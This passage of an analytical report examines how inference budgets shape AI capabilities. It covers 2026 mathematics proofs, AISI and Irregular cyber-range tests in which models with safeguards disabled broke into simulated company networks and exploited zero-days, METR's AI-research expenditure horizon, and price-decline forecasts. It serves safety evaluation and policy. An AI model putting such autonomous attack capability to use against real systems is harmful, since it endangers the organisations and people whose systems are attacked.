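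Two other results from the same months are even harder to add to a list of expenditures, because doing so would require token counts that include the failed attempts. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that on 16 October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. OpenAI released its own solution ten days later. In December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology about when two shapes count as the same.

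### What did the work

The costs above are too uneven for spending alone to explain who solved what. The table lists spending alongside the other factors that differed between cases.

| Result (2026) | Model | Inference cost | Human direction and related proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Internal OpenAI model | Low; no figure | Problem came from a larger collection |
| Ten problems, August | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | Under $2,000 each, successes only | People prepared the papers with the model |
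| Euler, September | New internal OpenAI model | $37,000–74,000 (estimate) | Human mathematicians had published a promising method |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Same model, updated during the run | $6.5 million or more (estimate) | Euler proof in the prompts; staff steered the groups |
| 372 results, October | Internal OpenAI model | $100–1,000 each, successes only (estimate) | Almost all from one prompt |
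| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal Claude models | Undisclosed; perhaps over $1 million | A mathematician chose the approach |

Quanta Magazine traces the central idea of the Navier–Stokes result to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a new solution that breaks down. By 2023, they had used this method to show that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an irregular outside force. Meeting the prize conditions still required making the force smooth. OpenAI's $6.5 million therefore paid for the last part of an approach that people had largely developed. The same sum spent before 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation appeared, might have achieved much less even with the same model.

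A human team took the same route with weaker models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked with Alpöge for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They made a breakthrough on 15 August, and a week later had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Expert direction can evidently make up for some of the difference between models, but it took many months of skilled labour.

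This work may also have influenced OpenAI's result. The rumour that prompted the run turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It made a solution seem within reach, and so made a large budget easier to justify. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that nobody had accessed specific user data for the project, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If it had, some of the model's apparent quality came from their expertise.

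The Riemann proof depended on the same factors, but in different proportions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge describes setting out to combine two ideas already present in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November, so the earlier partial result may have played the same role in this proof as the Euler proof did in the Navier–Stokes proof.

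### Why October points to the model

The October results had much less of this help. Most came from one agent and one prompt and cost $100 to $1,000 each, or 1/65,000 to 1/6,500 of the Navier–Stokes estimate. Yet some were on problems that specialists had worked on for decades. With this model, a first-rate result did not always require an extreme budget. If money had been the main constraint, there would probably be far fewer results of this quality at these prices.

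There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion, and the first is selection. A cheap attempt at each of 4,000 problems gets results only on those the model can solve cheaply, so any that would cost $1 million are among the 91% without a result. The average cost of the successes therefore doesn't show how much the rest would cost. Navier–Stokes may have been one of the problems that needed thousands of agents.

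The second is that an older model might have solved many of the same problems if someone had tried it. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, Alpöge reported that Claude Fable, which was already on sale to the public, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. According to eWeek, the model worked alone, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Those problems had stayed open partly because nobody had tried a good enough model on them. The same may be true of some of the 372, in which case they were solved partly because OpenAI decided to try thousands of problems.

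Alpöge's test understates how close the two models were, because it used only ten problems that OpenAI's model had already solved. Claude Fable got no credit for problems that it could solve but OpenAI's model could not. OpenAI's model also might not solve all ten again if someone repeated its attempts.

The October release is good evidence that budget did not limit most of these results, and moderate evidence that the new model made them possible. It does not settle how much of the Navier–Stokes proof to credit to the 10,000 agents. The expensive and the cheap results came from essentially the same model within about a month. The large expenditure therefore gave very little warning as a leading indicator, because the model that made it productive also made many comparable results cheap.

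Forecasters don't seem to have learned much from the record either. Mowshowitz notes that shortly before Alpöge's announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still around 2035. Many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts continuously, so their actual expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

### What a fair comparison would require

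To separate the effects of budget and model, someone would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. For Navier–Stokes, that means running GPT-6 Astra with 10,000 agents, and the newer model with one agent and then with a hundred. Every run would need the same tools, prompts and published literature. Half of the runs should also receive the Euler proof, so that the effect of the hint can be measured separately from the effect of spending.

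Repeating a $6.5 million run several times is hardly practical, but the Euler problem would serve almost as well. Running each of two models five times with a hint and five times without would take 20 runs. At $37,000 to $74,000 each, they would cost $0.7 to $1.5 million, less than a quarter of the Navier–Stokes estimate. Both models would have to be trained before September 2026 and use a copy of the internet from before then, because newer training data or web pages may include the published proofs.

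The October problems allow a cheaper test. An evaluator could draw 400 of the 4,000 at random and give them to an older model with the same budget and prompt. At the newer model's success rate, this sample would yield about 37 results. If the older model produced 30, the October results came mainly from giving the problems to a model at all, whereas if it produced three, they came mainly from the new model's greater capability. At $1,000 a problem, the test would cost at most $400,000.

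A similar test would show how much a larger budget helps. The evaluator could rerun the newer model on 100 problems it had failed to solve, with ten times the original budget for each, at a total cost of $100,000 to $1 million. If the model solved a large share of them, that would mean the October budget had limited its results. If it solved almost none, most of the remaining problems would require a better model or a much larger budget.

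Outsiders can do little of this at present. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a project to test AI on Erdős problems, it complained that the companies with the most impressive results had disclosed little about how they got them. Among other things, it wanted to know which problems they had tried, which scaffolds they had used and how much inference compute they had used. The October release was somewhat more open, giving the number of problems tried and the average compute. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A list of all 4,000 problems, with the tokens used on each, would let others run the comparison with any commercially available model.

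## Cyber-attack skills and other dangerous capabilities at high budgets

New models seem to have contributed more than large budgets to the mathematics results of 2026. Large budgets might matter more for dangerous capabilities, because a single success can do serious harm, and a government or criminal group may pay far more for it than an ordinary customer would. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where evaluators can build practice targets that show whether an attack worked. Agents can therefore check their attempts reliably, which makes a long search worthwhile.

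### What ten dollars revealed

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and Irregular raised the limits on their private tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt instead of its usual 2.5 million. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in the agent's loop of commands and results.

In AISI's tests, the agents' success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 kept improving at large budgets. Older models gained less, and many levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long runs.

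These larger budgets were still cheap. AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average was under $1 on easy tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. A month earlier, Carlini's C compiler had cost $20,000, so a list of record expenditures in dollars would have missed these results. They mattered for safety because evaluators had been allowing much less than the models could use.

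Irregular suggests tracking how the cost per success changes with the budget. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If those runs cost $0.40 and $10, the average cost per success is $8 at the small budget and about $33 at the large one. An attacker who can retry without restriction would prefer many short attempts, except on tasks that short attempts never solve.

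AISI warns that its samples were small and that it could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It also notes that METR's results suggest performance on some software engineering tasks may not keep improving in this way.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

Real intrusions take many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break through from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded no completions.

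Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so within weeks. AISI then tested a later saved version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

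| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
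| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

A run of 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, if three in ten runs succeeded, each completed attack would cost at most about $280, compared with $3,000 for twenty hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Newer models may cost more per token. This comparison fits Cunningham's view that agents either do a task cheaply or can't do it at all.

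Zero Energy, the hardest range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

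GPT-5.6 Sol was a strong model, with the best result on The Last Ones in the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It might have solved Zero Energy with $10,000 of inference, but nobody has published such an attempt. As far as published results show, this capability went from impossible to cheap when a new model arrived, with no period in which it was possible but expensive.

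### Access matters more than price

If a first demonstration costs $50, almost anyone can afford to repeat it. The main obstacles are the developer's safeguards and its control over who can use the model. Both disappear when a comparable model is released with open weights, because anyone can then download its parameters and remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models take four to seven months to match the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.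 Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

Open models can also be far cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's shorter tasks five months later. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But low prices did not make up for missing skills on The Last Ones. A 100-million-token run with V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but the model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another open model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

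The record expenditure does not measure the lead time that matters most for cyber-attacks, which is the time between the first restricted model with a skill and the first open model with that skill.

### How the budget changes the trend

AISI summarises progress on its shorter cyber tasks with a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time an expert would need, based on timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate against task length. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

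In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models at this budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI also found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model.

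A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at 4.7 months per doubling. An evaluator who spent perhaps tens of dollars more per task could therefore have measured this horizon about a year before the small-budget test would have shown it. This is one of the clearest examples of extra inference spending previewing later capabilities, and the cost was far below a spending record.

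The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it doubles about every 2.9 months at the larger one. Over a year, it would grow about 17-fold instead of sixfold.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extends the fitted curve beyond the available tasks. In May, AISI's longest task took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI had also said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. It is much more certain that the cap was hiding some ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt with the cap, and all six in every attempt without it.

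Tokens were probably not the only limit on these models. A twentyfold larger budget made the horizon only seven times as long, whereas AISI's estimates of the fewest tokens a task requires imply that it would have become at least 20 times as long if tokens were the only limit. One likely reason for the gap is that AISI based those estimates on the single success that used the fewest tokens, and an 80% success rate is harder to achieve.

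### Finding unknown flaws in real software

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. In September 2026, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them privately to the makers.

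Successful runs also cost substantially less than the older model's, assuming the same price per token. OpenAI found Astra significantly more token-efficient in its own cyber evaluation too. The new model therefore found more flaws and used less inference to find them, whereas AISI's other benchmarks had mainly shown an improvement in what the model could do.

The expected cost of finding a flaw also includes the failed runs. It is lower for someone who can search any program and concentrate on the weakest than for someone who must break into one well-protected system.

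Because of this difference, a record of single-task spending could miss a large search for vulnerabilities. If someone spent $1 million searching 10,000 programs, the record would list 10,000 unremarkable tasks at $100 each, even though the search might find dozens of serious flaws. To detect such campaigns, a forecaster would have to track total spending on vulnerability research as well as the largest amount spent on any one target.

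### AI research and the expenditure horizon

Agents that can do AI research pose a different kind of risk, because they could speed up AI development and leave people less time to notice and fix problems. Budgets matter here because agents have tended to do better than people when both have little to spend and worse when both have a lot. METR's expenditure horizon measures the budget at which people start to do better than agents.

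Let s_A(x) be the score that an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score that human experts reach with the same amount. METR defines the expenditure horizon as

the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

Strictly, the horizon is the supremum (least upper bound) of all such x. If agents beat people at every budget, the horizon is infinite. If that happened across all of AI research, it would meet many definitions of automating the field.

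METR (2026) began its comparison by estimating the cost of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR combined such interviews with a language model's estimates for the other records and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

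METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days, including the cost of running experiments on 32 GPUs. The models started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on it, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and a speedup of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth adopting.

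These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR points out that the models' ranking changes much less than the dollar amounts, which makes the measure more useful for comparing models than for setting a danger level in dollars.

Experiments took about 70 to 90% of the money in most runs, so a $10,000 run typically included only $1,000 to $3,000 of inference. METR thinks its setup used experiments wastefully, but doubts that cheaper runs would have raised the maximum speedup much. It thinks this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, such as better settings for existing methods, and extra spending achieves less once they have found most of these.

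In July 2026, companies therefore had little reason to spend large sums on agents working alone on this kind of problem. A sudden rise in such spending could mean that the horizon had lengthened. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so its results probably understate what current models can do. The results also leave out people and agents working together, who could achieve more than either alone.

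### Biology and the pace of the laboratory

Biology is a harder case because much of the feedback has to come from a laboratory, and a plausible answer can be wrong for reasons that only an experiment would reveal. Someone who needs only a few answers could afford a lot of inference for each, but Ord notes in a report for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, that extra inference helps most when a solution can be objectively verified.

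AISI's large-budget tests did not include laboratory work. The closest benchmark was HealthBench, on which extra tokens barely helped. AISI suggests that the benefits of extra compute may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, which describes much of experimental biology.

As a harmless example, suppose a model designs enzymes to break down plastic. Each design costs $1 of inference, testing it costs $200, and one design in a thousand works. The expected cost of the first success is $201,000, of which $1,000 is inference. Making inference free would reduce the total by only half a percent.

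Now suppose $100 of inference is spent on each design, and the model predicts the test results well enough that one design in 50 works. The expected cost drops to $15,000 because the laboratory has far fewer designs to test. Extra inference can therefore save a lot of laboratory work if the model's predictions are accurate enough to separate good designs from bad ones, but otherwise it only produces more untested designs.

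The time that experiments take is another limit. If each test takes two weeks and each design depends on the previous result, ten rounds take 20 weeks whether one agent works on the problem or 10,000 do. Automated laboratories could shorten each round or run more tests at once, and accurate simulations could replace some tests. Evidence on those developments would be a better indicator of dangerous biological capabilities than the largest inference expenditure.

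A model whose performance on biology tasks does not improve with a larger inference budget could still be dangerous, because it may already be able to give harmful information in a single cheap answer. Evaluators therefore need to test what a model reveals at ordinary budgets and how much it helps people in the laboratory, even if they also test it with a large token budget.

### Which budget a safety judgement should assume

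Noam Brown gives $10 million as the amount a state could spend on one task. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) puts the budget of a typical safety evaluation at less than $100. Brown recommends plotting scores against compute and time, then using the plots to estimate what a model could do with far more inference than the evaluator can afford. In the ICML talk, Brown also calls for developers to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

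Brown calls large-scale inference a window into the future, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the 9-fold to 900-fold annual declines measured on benchmarks, that 10,000-fold fall would take between 16 months and a little over four years, so the time to prepare would still be limited.

AISI's and Irregular's cyber runs fit Brown's description, since they typically cost less than $100. A $10 million attempt would cost at least 100,000 times as much, which is almost 17 doublings of the budget. If each doubling kept adding the same number of percentage points, the gain would be very large, but no published test shows whether the trend continues that far. Current evidence is consistent with both a major new capability at $10 million and no further gain.

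The right budget also depends on what the attacker could do without AI. A state that employs skilled hackers gains little from spending $3,000 on inference for a job its staff could do for the same price. A $10 million budget matters when it would let the state do something its staff can't, or do much more of what they already can. For a person with no hacking skills, a $50 attack could make a much bigger difference, and far more people have $50 than $10 million.

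McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high compute show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at low compute show how accessible misuse would be. A safety judgement should therefore consider at least the budget an ordinary individual could afford and the budget the richest plausible attacker would spend on that particular goal. Evaluators should also test cyber-attack skills without safeguards if attackers might remove or evade them.

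How long a model will remain available also matters. The developer of a closed model can restrict it if attacks become cheaper, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Anyone judging an open model should therefore allow for several years of cheaper chips and better scaffolds. They shouldn't assume the model's running cost will fall as fast as the price of a given result, because much of that price decline comes from newer models.

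Some current rules don't specify how much inference a model may use to reach a risk threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Read literally, these conditions cover a model that needs $10 million of inference to meet them as well as one that needs $50, but an evaluator who stops at $100 would find only the $50 model.

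Ord reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to take inference compute into account. That requirement does not by itself set a dollar amount. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which would be large enough to show that a model has stopped solving harder tasks. This is a sensible stopping rule when performance levels off early, but otherwise someone still has to decide how much a plausible attacker would spend.

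### The effect on training-compute thresholds

Many AI rules use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord argues that extra inference weakens such thresholds because it could let a model below a threshold match one above it on the few tasks that matter to an attacker.

The token counts in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis imply that about 14 times the inference makes up for a tenfold gap in training compute, while the summary published by MIRI gives a figure of 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude). At either rate, an attacker could close that gap cheaply on a single task. If a cyber run costs $10 with a model trained at the EU threshold, a model with a tenth of the training compute might do as well for $140 to $250, assuming the same price per token.

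For a thousandfold gap, the same rates give $30,000 to $160,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. But this calculation assumes that the weaker model keeps improving as inference spending rises, and the plateaus MIRI found make that doubtful. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference weakens training thresholds without making them useless. The benchmarks in that analysis do not show where the plateau lies for a determined attack on one target.

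Using inference during training can also weaken the thresholds. A developer can run a model at great expense to produce high-quality solutions, train a new model on them, and repeat. Each new model might then do cheaply what the last one could do only with a large budget. MIRI found that the cost of running one set of benchmarks had fallen about 73-fold a year, which makes this approach more affordable, but its data can't show whether developers are using the approach successfully. Ord points out that such progress could stay inside a company, without the public or regulators knowing how capable its best model had become.

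Ord considers a second, lower training-compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would catch more of the models that matter, but the boundary would be less clear. The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do when evaluators give them a large inference budget. Ord says that SB 53 doesn't allow this, whereas Article 51 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Training compute would still help regulators choose which models to test first, since the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute.

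## How fast spending limits rise and prices fall

A government that sees an expensive new capability will want to know how soon ordinary users can afford it. That depends on what the first success cost, how fast that cost falls and how fast ordinary budgets grow.

### A formula for the lead time

Suppose a result would cost C dollars of inference today. The largest budget anyone will spend on one task is R, and an ordinary budget is B. Each year, the cost falls by a factor f, the largest budget grows by a factor g, and ordinary budgets grow by a factor h. After t years, the result costs C/f^t and the largest budget is R × g^t. Somebody can first obtain the result when the two are equal, after

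t₁ = ln(C/R) / ln(f × g) years.

The result becomes common when its cost falls to an ordinary budget, after

t₂ = ln(C/B) / ln(f × h) years.

The lead time starts at the first success, so let R and B now be the budgets on that date. The cost and the ordinary budget meet after L years, when R/f^L = B × h^L. The earlier lead-time formula therefore needs only an extra factor for the growth of ordinary budgets:

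L = ln(R/B) / ln(f × h) years.

The formula for t₂ does not include the largest budget. Spending more on a first demonstration makes it happen earlier but does not make the result common any sooner, so the warning is longer. If the largest budget grew tenfold each year while costs fell tenfold each year and ordinary budgets stayed the same, each year's new results would have a lead time one year longer than the previous year's.

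For example, the low estimate for the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, $6.5 million, is 32,500 times the $200 monthly price of ChatGPT Pro.

| Assumption | Calculation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall fivefold a year | ln(32,500) / ln(5) | 6.5 years |
| Costs fall tenfold a year | ln(32,500) / ln(10) | 4.5 years |
| Costs fall tenfold and ordinary budgets triple | ln(32,500) / ln(30) | 3.1 years |

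Anyone can already read the Navier–Stokes proof for nothing, so these figures are for a new proof of similar difficulty.

It is doubtful that ordinary budgets will triple each year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that the nominal prices of the main subscriptions have mostly stayed the same, although developers have added more expensive plans, such as the $200 plan alongside the $20 one. Budgets at work can be much larger. Some of Apple's software engineers are reportedly allowed to use up to $300 in tokens a day.

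### Why a new model can make the lead time much shorter

In the formula, cost falls smoothly, but the cost of a particular result tends to fall in steps. It may barely change for months and then drop sharply when a developer releases a model that is better at that task.

Noam Brown roughly estimated that each new model, arriving every two or three months, cuts the cost of a hard result 10- to 100-fold. At that pace, a 32,500-fold gap would close in three to five releases, or 6 to 15 months, instead of 4.5 years. The lead time can also be zero. No model had solved AISI's hardest cyber range at any tested budget until one solved it for about $50.

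### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of reaching a given benchmark score. For each model, they took the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest token price on offer. They recovered these prices from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the equation

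ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ shows how the price of an unchanged score moves. That price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main fits leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME competition, which the team summarises as 5 to 10 times a year. These estimates are imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond, which would put the lead time in the example between 4 and 12 years. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7, with an interval of 0.7 to 32, so prices there may have risen.

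The price of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models, but only 1.7-fold a year among the lowest-scoring ones.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold fall in prices each year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Cheaper chips contributed less. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or 1.4-fold a year. Most of the rest probably came from competition, which squeezed profit margins. Margins can't shrink indefinitely, so prices will keep falling at this pace only if models and software keep improving.

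Epoch AI's older estimate that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer because it writes so many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also used more models and left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

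*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports annual declines of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

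They also found that the decline slows with time. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score is falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason is that a developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year.

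With this slowdown, the $6.5 million result in the worked example takes 4.9 years to fall to $200, longer than it would at a constant 13-fold rate. This assumes that the annual rate of price decline falls evenly on a logarithmic scale from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there. The result would cost about $19,000 after those two years, so a company could afford it long before an individual could.

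In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a much slower decline from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or a factor of about two. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from which models each study tracked. Zhu's index covers models across the market, including many that a buyer looking for the lowest price would never choose, while Roodman looked for the cheapest model at each score. Gundlach and colleagues also found slower price declines when they included every model (3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond). The cheapest model matters more for the lead time, because a result is available at an ordinary budget as soon as any model on sale can deliver it within that budget.

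| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Lead time from $6.5 million to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, whole market | 2.1-fold | 14 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 6.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 4.2 years |
| Roodman, average of five benchmarks | 13-fold | 4.1 years |
| Roodman and Bye, with the slowdown | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | 4.9 years |
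| Epoch AI's older range | 9- to 900-fold | 1.5 to 4.7 years |

All of these rates come from benchmark questions that cost at most a few dollars each, so applying them to a result that cost millions is a large extrapolation. Posted prices can also fall because investors are covering a developer's losses, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out. The price of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell far faster than most of these rates. A tenfold price drop per year seems a reasonable central assumption, but forecasts based on it could easily be off by several years in either direction.

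### The best score keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the top score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This cost can rise even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but reaching the next top score takes 100 times as much inference, the new top score costs ten times as much as the old one.

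This increase is the closest thing to a systematic measurement of g, the growth in the largest budget, but it is a poor proxy. It is based on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark, and their costs come from standard test runs, in which nobody was trying to spend as much as possible.

The benchmarks also differed in how much of the progress came from higher spending. At a constant price, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast as they did without a price limit. On the mock AIME, budget limits hardly slowed progress, and ten cents could buy roughly the same performance as a dollar had three months earlier.

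The known record has grown far faster than 18-fold a year. It rose from about $20,000 for the C compiler in February 2026 to $6.5 million in September, a 325-fold increase in seven months. Another such increase would take it to $2.1 billion by April 2027, but limits on chips, time and money make that unlikely.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects by imagining large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups, each spending a constant amount on training. As training gets cheaper, each in turn can afford a new capability. For one image-recognition benchmark, the cost of training a model to a given accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But large investors also get more for their money each year, so they can stay ahead even as others reach the capabilities that large investors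 had earlier.

The same logic applies to inference. Suppose costs fall tenfold a year, and one buyer always has $6.5 million per task and another $200. After two years, the $200 budget covers results that used to cost $20,000, and the $6.5 million budget covers results that used to cost $650 million, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Access to inference can spread faster than access to training, because customers can rent the leader's model as soon as it goes on sale. Pilz and colleagues assumed instead that each group uses only models it has trained. If the developer keeps the model to itself, others have to wait for a rival or an open model. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated the general lag of open-weight models at about four months.

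Whether the richer buyer also stays ahead in capability depends on how one measures capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare two developers whose effective computing grows by factors of a and b each year, with b larger than a. They call a measure P "meek" if the gap between the two eventually disappears, so that

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows,

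where C₀ is the computing both start with. The team proved that any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more computing never lowers it. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. They extend the argument to inference budgets.

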